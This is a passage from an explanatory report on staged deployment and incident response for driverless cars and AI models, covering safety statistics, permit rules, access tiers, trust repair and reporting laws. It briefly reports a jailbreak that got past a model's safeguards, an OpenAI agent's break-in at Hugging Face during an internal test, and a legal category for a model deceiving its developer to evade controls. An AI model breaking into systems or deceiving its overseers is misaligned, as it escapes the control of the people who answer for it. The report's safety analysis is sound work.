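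Evidence from simulation or from similar systems can correct this. If an assessor counts it as b extra trips without a failure, the chance becomes (n + b) / (n + b + m). Suppose a service has completed 10,000 real trips and a million simulated ones, and the assessor counts each simulated trip as a tenth of a real one. The chance of completing another 100,000 trips without a failure rises from 9% to 52%. That weight is a judgment, and it should be close to zero for any danger the simulator leaves out. Cruise's software made no allowance for another car throwing a pedestrian into the taxi's path, and a simulator from the same engineers might have had the same gap.

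Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, applied conservative Bayesian inference to this question. An assessor using their method only has to state how likely they think it is that the system has no fault that could cause an accident.

| Size of next stage, relative to all use so far | Chance of no failure, flat prior | Initial confidence in a fault-free system needed for a 90% chance | Needed for a 95% chance |
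|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 83% | 26% | 50% |
| Equal | 50% | 67% | 82% |
| 3 times | 25% | 80% | 90% |
| 10 times | 9% | 86% | 93% |
| 100 times | 1% | 89% | 95% |

An assessor who starts 86% sure that the system has no such fault can be 90% confident about a tenfold expansion, but nearly all of that confidence was there before the first trip. Bishop and colleagues think high initial confidence is plausible for simple vehicles in controlled places such as mines. They don't expect it for cars that rely on machine learning in ordinary traffic, where they would use this simple version of the method only for early testing. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that a car has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometers and wants at least a 90% chance of no accident. The company could run one test car for a month, then three, then nine.

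Early stages are most useful for ruling out the worst possibilities. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) imagined an assessor who is 90% sure that a system fails once in ten million missions but allows a 10% chance that it fails once in a hundred. The average risk is then about one in a thousand, and almost all of it comes from the 10% doubt. A thousand missions without a failure would practically eliminate that doubt, because a system that bad would almost certainly have failed by then.

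### Choosing the steps

When a fleet is growing, an assessor can be confident of avoiding an accident for less time than when its size is fixed. In another of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years without an accident. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, the period for which an assessor can be 95% confident that no accident will happen drops to ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period never falls below 15 months, which leaves more time to spot problems.

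All these formulas hold only if the next stage resembles the last one. Safe trips in easy conditions are much weaker evidence of safety in hard ones, so each serious hazard needs its own stage. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which an assessor starts 80% confident that a vehicle is safe enough in new conditions. After 200 failure-free test scenarios in those conditions, confidence rises to 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises it only to 90%, and more of them would add very little. The new conditions in this example were actually milder than the old ones.

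A company can also plan its stages carefully and still group together conditions that should be separate. Waymo treated freeways as a separate stage and, as Sataua notes, drove on them for years before it offered passengers freeway trips in California. Its cars still drove into construction zones. Roadworks probably needed their own stage, with a specialist behind the wheel until the cars had handled many different closures.

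Separate stages also make it easier to retreat. California could ban Waymo from freeways and leave its city service running because the two were easy to tell apart. A company can plan for this by making sure it can switch off each risky function separately.

The harder a step is to reverse, the more evidence a company should want before taking it. Letting people download a model therefore calls for more evidence than updating a chatbot, which the company can roll back. With cars, a company can update a small part of the fleet first. If the new software has a fault, most cars still run the old version, and the company can compare the two versions on the same streets.

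### Stopping conditions

A company should also decide before each stage what would make it stop. For harms that are common enough to count, it can set a limit that a safe system would seldom reach. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a stage of 10 million miles would produce 7.7 injuries on average. If the company pauses at the 13th injury, it has a 5% chance of stopping a fleet that matches human drivers and a 76% chance of stopping one with twice their injury rate.

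Severe failures are too rare for a limit like this, so a single event has to be enough to halt deployment. The day after the crash in San Francisco, Cruise's chief executive and chief operating officer decided to keep the taxis running. If the company had agreed a year earlier to ground the fleet whenever a taxi drove on after hitting a pedestrian, they would not have had to make that decision. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts about its agents is a condition of this kind.

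Strict conditions for halting a service can backfire, because staff who know that a "severe" report will trigger a halt have a reason to call the event something milder. Someone outside the team that runs the service should therefore classify the event. The company should also write down what evidence it would need to resume the service. Otherwise, it may resume the service once the bad publicity fades.

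### California's permit stages

California's driverless-car rules, revised in April 2026, require companies to deploy in stages. According to the California DMV, a company must test with a safety driver, then test without one, and only then apply to run a commercial service. Each test stage requires 50,000 miles for cars or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and the company must also prepare a safety case.

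These distances are long enough to reveal a clumsy system but not a moderately dangerous one. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour would cover 50,000 miles in 20 hours. If they were ten times as likely as human drivers to injure someone, they would still have about a 68% chance of covering that distance without an injury. By the rule of three, even a stage with no injuries would rule out only injury rates above about 78 times the human rate. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the safety case.

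Companies also expand most after they get their last permit. With a flat prior, a company that has driven 50,000 miles without a severe failure has a 5% chance of reaching a million without one. The DMV can cap a fleet in response to trouble, but that power doesn't set a schedule for growth.

The revised rules do more to reveal near misses. Companies must report hard braking, system failures and cars that get stuck, as well as crashes. Since July 1, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington (2026). If an officer sees a driverless taxi run a red light and narrowly miss a cyclist, the DMV could now learn about it.

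Local emergency officials can also order driverless cars out of an area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. Such an order might keep the cars away from a fire, but it can't help with a danger nobody has noticed yet.

### Previews, rollouts and access tiers for AI

AI companies design their own stages. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, because it was so good at hacking. The program grew from about 50 organizations to roughly 200 in early June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on June 9, less than three months after calling Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out.

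Fable 5 had safeguards that passed risky requests to an older, weaker model. Anthropic deliberately made them oversensitive, and they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Three days after the launch, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards. It disabled Fable 5 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5, for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

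The preview was a poor test for this problem. Vetted security teams can find a model's ordinary faults and show how well it hacks, but they have little reason to attack its safeguards. The suspension also shows why it helps to be able to restrict access for only some users. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut out Americans too, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality.

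Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The filter works well against casual users but less well against persistent ones. If it blocked exactly 99% of attempts, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

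Anthropic has kept the two access tiers for what its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. This lets the company loosen restrictions on one function at a time. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the public model could now look for software vulnerabilities but still could not write code to exploit them.

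Access tiers make misuse by strangers harder. They protect much less against a fault in the model, which both tiers share, or against an approved organization that misuses its access. They also don't cover what a company does with a model internally. Anthropic admitted in September that its automated checks gave it less insight into very long tasks and groups of agents, and that it tested too few impossible tasks. The internal test that led to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face involved all three.

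Companies also release updates gradually, starting with a small share of users. This quickly exposes common, visible faults such as crashes or garbled answers, but it is much less useful for rare harms. Suppose a company tries an update on 1% of conversations for a week and sees no failures. The first week of full release will include 100 times as many conversations, and with a flat prior on the failure rate, the chance of getting through that week without a failure is only about 1%. A short trial would also miss harm that builds up over months, or behavior that users enjoy, like GPT-4o's flattery.

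### Whether waiting costs lives

Delaying an automated system can also lead to deaths that the system would have prevented. *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, a 2017 RAND Corporation study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, makes this case with a model of American road deaths. It compares 500 scenarios that vary in when driverless cars arrive, how fast people adopt them and how fast the cars improve. One policy allows the cars onto the market once they are 10% safer than the average human driver. The alternatives delay them until they are 75% or 90% safer.

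According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the early release of autonomous vehicles saved more lives than waiting in nearly all scenarios over 15 years and in every scenario over 30. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths, according to RAND. An important reason is that the cars improve faster once on the road, so an early start also brings the much safer cars sooner.

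In practice, nobody could tell when a car had become 10% safer. Even for injuries, which are much more common than deaths, demonstrating a 10% improvement with 95% confidence would take about 450 million miles, far more than Waymo had driven by June 2026. A regulator who tried to apply the 10% rule might approve a car that was 10% worse.

The other main objection is that an early disaster could turn people against the technology and delay the safer cars. Bishop and colleagues mention a manufacturer's fear that any accident early in a new model's life could put buyers off. If an accident put buyers off across the industry, an early release could cause more deaths than it prevented.

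A simple example shows how long the delay would have to be. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) gives more than 35,000 American road deaths in 2015. Suppose driverless cars take over a fifth of all driving, which would otherwise involve 7,000 deaths a year. Cars that are 10% safer save 700 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer save 6,300. Assume at first that the safer cars will be ready in ten years whatever happens. Releasing the early version now saves 7,000 lives by then. If a disaster at the end of the ten years keeps all driverless cars off the road, the gain is gone after

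7,000 / 6,300 ≈ 1.1 years

or about 13 months. The share of driving doesn't affect this answer, because it changes both savings equally.

Now suppose, as Kalra and Groves did, that driverless cars improve with experience on the road, and that an early release makes the safer version ready in five years instead of ten. The early cars save 3,500 lives in those five years, and having the safer ones five years sooner saves another 31,500. A disaster just before the safer cars arrived would have to keep all driverless cars off the road for about five and a half years to cancel the gain. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much driving in real traffic improves the cars, and on whether a small fleet could improve them as much.

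If the chance of a disaster is only one in ten, the delay would have to be ten times as long to cancel the gain on average, or 11 years in the first case. So far, no crash has stopped driverless cars across the United States for even a year. Uber's road tests stopped for nine months and Cruise's service never came back, but their competitors kept going. A whole industry can suffer for longer, though, as nuclear power did after Three Mile Island.

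Staging is a compromise between the two positions. A small fleet can provide data from real traffic while exposing few people to an undiscovered fault, but it also saves few lives. The case for expanding the fleet faster gets stronger as evidence of safety accumulates.

### Too little caution when others share the cost

When one company's failure damages trust in its rivals, that company has too little reason to be careful. Suppose a release carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the company $2 billion and its competitors another $6 billion. Three more months of testing would cost $50 million and remove the risk. The industry as a whole would be better off if the company ran the tests, because they would prevent $80 million in expected losses. But only $20 million of that is the company's own, so it saves money by skipping them.

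Longoni and colleagues' experiments suggest that this kind of spillover is real but moderate. A failure can also benefit rivals, if customers leave the company that failed and switch to them. Waymo kept expanding after Cruise closed. The risk of losing customers to a competitor gives a company another reason to be cautious. The incentive to take risks is probably strongest when the public can't tell the companies apart.

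Common rules can correct the incentive by making every company run the tests, so that no company falls behind its competitors by being careful. California's mileage requirements do this in a small way. A regulator could go further and tie the size of each expansion to the company's record so far, or make companies report severe failures and near misses to one another quickly. After the Cruise crash, for example, every other robotaxi company had reason to check whether its own cars might keep driving with someone underneath.

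Companies can also agree on standards themselves. According to Anthropic's *Newsroom*, when Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Companies could then commit in advance to restricting a model when someone finds a jailbreak above a certain level, and officials would have a clearer basis for ordering a narrow restriction instead of a broad one. But a voluntary standard is least effective for the companies where it matters most, because those that are behind their rivals and short of money gain the most by ignoring it.

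High mandatory thresholds may protect the companies already in the market, because a large company can drive 500,000 test miles much more easily than a new one. And if every company has to pass the same test, they may all overlook the same danger.

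## Responding to a severe incident

Even a carefully staged deployment can injure someone, and the company then has only hours to decide what to stop and what to say. Psychologists have mostly studied what to say. Their research on trust repair covers the apologies, explanations, promises and fixes that people or companies offer after a failure.

### Apologies and denials by people

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) showed 200 students a filmed job interview with an accountant. The interviewer said she had been accused of understating a client's income on a tax return. In some versions she was accused of not knowing the tax rules, and in others of doing it on purpose. She then either apologized and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

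An apology generally worked better when the allegation concerned the accused woman's competence, and a denial worked better when it concerned her integrity. This pattern appeared on three of the five measures of trust in the first experiment, including willingness to hire her, and on four of five in a second with 444 students.

Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by what people infer from a single act. A skilled person can have a bad day, but an unskilled one can't produce an excellent performance, so one failure is weak evidence of incompetence. Dishonest people often behave honestly, but people assume that honest ones never cheat, so a single fraud seems to prove dishonesty. An apology admits guilt and promises improvement. After a mistake, the admission does little harm and the promise is believable, but after a fraud, the admission is very damaging and few people believe the promise.

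Machines don't fit this reasoning well. It suggests that failures should affect trust more than successes do when the failures reveal dishonesty, and less when they reveal incompetence. In Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition task, an aid's mistakes affected trust more than its successes did, although nobody thought the aid was dishonest. Software doesn't get tired or distracted as people do, so people have more reason to treat one failure as evidence that it will fail again.

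Denying an allegation is risky because evidence of guilt may appear later. In the second experiment, participants also read a ruling by the state accountancy board. When the board found the accountant guilty, participants trusted her less if she had denied the allegation than if she had apologized. But in cases of deliberate fraud, a guilty accountant who had denied it did hardly any worse on most measures than one who had apologized.

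Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, found a similar result for a company accused of corruption. Even when the evidence was strong, denial restored belief in the company's integrity and goodwill more than an apology did, and the two worked equally well on the other measures. They studied only immediate reactions. They note that most earlier experiments on corporate crises favored apologies, and that many of those involved accidents, such as plane crashes, which a company can hardly deny.

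A driverless-car crash is closer to the plane crash because the car records it. The company will usually have to hand over the recording, and regulators, unlike the students, can punish a false account. A crash is at first a failure of competence, for which an apology should work. If the company hides part of it, people also have a reason to doubt its integrity, and an apology does much less good. Cruise went through both stages in the three weeks before California suspended its permits.

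### Apologies by machines

*Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions* (Quinn, 2018) applied Kim and colleagues' design to software. Seventy-four students chose taxi fares with the help of an automated system that failed in a fifth of trials and then apologized or denied responsibility. Apologies again worked better after failures of competence than after failures of integrity. After denials, the type of failure made no significant difference. Perhaps the students found it hard to see software as dishonest.

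Repeated failures are harder to repair. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that made mistakes and then offered an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. The study had 240 participants, and the robot made three mistakes (University of Michigan School of Information, *Robot*, 2023). None of the four responses fully restored the robot's trustworthiness, and denials worked worst throughout. Apologies, explanations and promises restored people's belief that the robot meant well, but not their belief in its ability or integrity.

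*When Robots Say No* (2025) suggests caution about this result because trust may not have had time to recover before the next mistake. In a similar experiment, described in Esterwood and Robert's *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (2023), the robot picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth of ten tries, and a person who made mistakes that often would also struggle to win back trust.

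*Robot Broken Promise?* found in an online experiment that trust fell significantly when a robot made a promise and then broke it, compared with when it gave a general apology. A company that announces a fix is making a similar promise, so a second failure may damage trust in it more than if it had only apologized.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) measured trust at each step as thirty people at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot. The robot fetched foam bricks in one task and counted them in another. In each task it succeeded once and failed once, then showed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance.

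| Average trust, out of 100 | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Share of the loss recovered | 44% | 38% |

The weaker recovery after the counting failure may come from differences between the tasks rather than from the effect of a second failure. The counting task came second in the published sequence, but Naderi and colleagues varied the order between participants. No group had a robot that failed without apologizing, so some of the recovery might have happened without an apology. After the robot apologized for the fetching failure, ratings of its warmth returned to the high 70s, while ratings of its competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s.

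The best summary of this research is a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert, described in Hindi (2025), *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*. The analysis combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants and compared each response with no response. Apologies and explanations worked best. The overall effect was statistically significant, but Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

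Two studies of robots can help a company choose its words after a failure. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, found that long explanations did most to repair trust after a delivery robot failed, while denials did most to prevent the loss of trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues found that people trusted a puzzle robot more if it acknowledged placing or gripping a piece wrongly. Saying that "something might have gone wrong" worked about as well as naming the error and correcting it. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a company can admit a failure before it knows the cause.

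### From wrong boxes to injuries

In the box-picking experiment, participants could lose a point and perhaps a $5 bonus because of a mistake. Nobody has tested an apology on people whose relative has just been injured by a driverless car. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people forgive minor failures easily, but that trust recovers only partially after failures that threaten safety. The small effects found in the laboratory would therefore probably be even smaller after a severe failure.

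In the experiments, the robot apologized to the person it had let down, whereas after a crash, an executive speaks for the company to an audience that has mostly never used the product. Regulators also need a reason to believe that the failure won't happen again, which an apology can't provide.

Words alone recovered little trust even when the harm was trivial. That result probably carries over to severe incidents, so after an injury a company will have to rebuild trust mostly through its actions.

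### The first days

Nobody has randomly assigned companies to different responses, so the evidence for each step comes from a few cases and from reasoning about what could go wrong.

After a severe incident, a company should first stop or narrow the service, because in the first hours it rarely knows whether the cause was a freak event or a fault that every unit shares. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the fault is common enough for the fleet to injure someone every five days. Running for three more weeks, as Cruise did, would then cause 0.84 more injuries on average (0.2 × 21 / 5). If the danger is clearly confined to one setting, such as freeways, the company can suspend service there and keep running elsewhere. Otherwise, it should suspend all service until it knows how far the danger extends.

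Next, the company should preserve the records before anyone changes the system. These include sensor recordings, logs, staff messages and an exact copy of the software that failed. This is urgent for systems that update remotely, because an update that fixes the fault can also overwrite the evidence of it. For a chatbot, the records should include the standing instructions and the whole conversation, since the same model can answer differently without them.

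The company should give regulators a written account that separates what it knows, what it suspects and what it hasn't yet found out, with a date for the next update. Cruise relied on a video instead. One written sentence saying that its car had dragged a pedestrian would have prevented the later dispute over what officials had seen.

Early accounts often contain mistakes, so the company should assign someone to check every statement against new evidence and send corrections to everyone who received the original. Corrections should be prompt, because an honest mistake starts to look like deceit if staff know about it and leave it uncorrected.

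### Reporting duties in December 2026

The law sets a minimum for some of these reports. The rules differ most in what triggers them.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Makers and operators of cars with driver assistance or automated driving | A death, hospital treatment, an air bag going off, or a pedestrian or cyclist being hit; for automated driving, also a tow-away | 5 days | In force |
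| California's SB 53 | Developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | A safety incident | 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | A "serious incident" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | High-risk duties postponed |
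| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025 |

SB 53 sets a high threshold. It covers death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or after someone steals or tampers with it. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property in a single incident. The last category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so only this last category could have applied, and lawyers could dispute every part of it. A suicide linked to a chatbot probably wouldn't qualify.

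The EU's definition is broader, but its most detailed deadlines have little force yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own safety laws. Two of its provisions are still worth copying: a provider can send an incomplete first report and finish it later, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

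### Who investigates

A company can't credibly investigate itself after a severe failure, but the alternatives have weaknesses of their own.

| | Public safety board | Law firm hired by the company | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | NTSB on the Uber death | Quinn Emanuel on Cruise | METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face break-in |
| Who sets the questions | The board | The client | The evaluator, within what the company allows |
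| Can it compel evidence? | Yes | No, but the client can order its staff to cooperate | No |
| Time taken | About 20 months | Under four months | Six days on site |

The NTSB is the most independent of the three, but it depends on the company's engineers to explain their system. It is also too slow to guide a decision about restarting next month, and it covers only transport, so it would not investigate a break-in by an AI agent.

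A law firm can investigate quickly and read everything its client holds, but its duty is to that client, who chooses the questions. Quinn Emanuel, for example, didn't interview the regulators who felt misled. Outside evaluators have technical skills that most law firms lack, but they need the company's permission to work and may want to be invited back.

These investigators answer different questions, so a company may need more than one. An evaluator can establish within weeks what the system did, while a law firm examines who knew about it and when. A public board with authority over the case, if there is one, can later check both accounts. The company can make any investigation more credible by publishing the investigators' instructions at the start and letting them report without its approval, except for narrow redactions that they disclose.

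### Fixing the fault and proving the fix

A fix has to cover more than the event that exposed the fault. Regulators let the 737 MAX fly again only after Boeing also dealt with a computer fault that played no part in either crash. Waymo's cars, by contrast, returned to freeways after a recall and drove into another construction zone.

Engineers can begin by running the old software through the new tests. If the old version passes, the tests don't reproduce the failure, and a pass by the new version doesn't show that the fix works. People who didn't write the fix should then invent variations, such as a pedestrian thrown from the other side or cones in an unusual pattern, because engineers tend to test their own fixes against the cases they had in mind when writing them.

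The rule of three gives a rough estimate of how much evidence is enough. Suppose a car used to drive into one in every 200 freeway construction closures it met. About 600 closures in a row without an error would show, with 95% confidence, that the new rate is below the old one. Showing that the rate has fallen at least tenfold would take about 6,000. With specialists at the wheel, a hundred cars that each met one closure a day would reach the first target in six days and the second in two months. The test has to count closures because a million miles of open freeway would provide almost no evidence about this fault.

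The company should also find out why its earlier checks missed the problem. If a safety review approved the faulty version, the company can't rely on the same review alone to show that the new one is safe. It should then restart with a smaller service than the one that failed, and with a written condition for stopping again. This is slower and more expensive than relaunching the full service at once, but it limits the harm if the investigators found the wrong cause.

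### Disclosure and lawsuits

Lawyers often tell a company to say nothing after an injury, since a court may treat an apology as an admission. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) compared this silence with apology and denial. The reasoning in Kim and colleagues' earlier paper implies that silence should do badly after either kind of failure, because it neither disputes the company's guilt nor promises improvement.

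American law reduces the legal risk of responding openly to an incident. Under federal rules of evidence, an injured person generally can't use a later repair to prove that the company was negligent or the product defective. A federal statute also bars the use of the NTSB's final reports in lawsuits for damages. Apologies are protected less consistently. Many states have apology laws, but these often cover only medical care, and some protect expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault.

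A company can also state facts without accepting blame. For example, "The car moved about 20 feet with the woman underneath it" leaves open who was legally responsible. The victim's lawyers would almost certainly have obtained the recording, so withholding that fact could delay a claim but was unlikely to defeat it. Cruise's reported settlement with the woman was small compared with the billions GM had put into the business before it closed.

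Early disclosure can, however, bring an investigation or a suspension that a vaguer report might have at least delayed. A company that gives a regulator its lawyer's analysis may also lose the right to keep that analysis confidential in court. It can reduce this risk by having engineers write a factual timeline for officials and keeping legal advice in a separate document. Employees who might face charges need lawyers of their own, because the company's interest in openness can conflict with theirs.

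Regulators can encourage companies to disclose failures by punishing concealment much more heavily than the failure itself and by giving credit for prompt, complete reports. SB 53 instead exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. This should make companies more candid with the state, but it leaves the public with only the anonymized summaries that officials must publish from 2027.

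### When trust recovers before safety does

Restoring trust can be dangerous if the fault remains. In Naderi and colleagues' study, a robot's apology for a failed delivery raised trust in it by 8.6 points, though there was no evidence that it would deliver the next brick. A warm apology from a carmaker could similarly persuade drivers to stop watching the road before the fault is fixed.

The right target is calibrated trust, which may be lower than trust was before the failure. Naderi and colleagues describe "trust dampening", in which a system displays its limits or its level of confidence so that people don't rely on it too much. When a company apologizes for a severe failure, it could also dampen trust by naming the conditions in which the product still isn't safe.

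The company could also publish failure rates for the repaired function alongside its trust surveys. If trust in a taxi's freeway driving returns to its old level after 50 construction closures, when the tests require 6,000, the company should correct its customers' impression rather than celebrate it. Few companies would volunteer to do this, since it might discourage customers who are coming back, so a regulator may have to make publishing the figures a condition of the restart.
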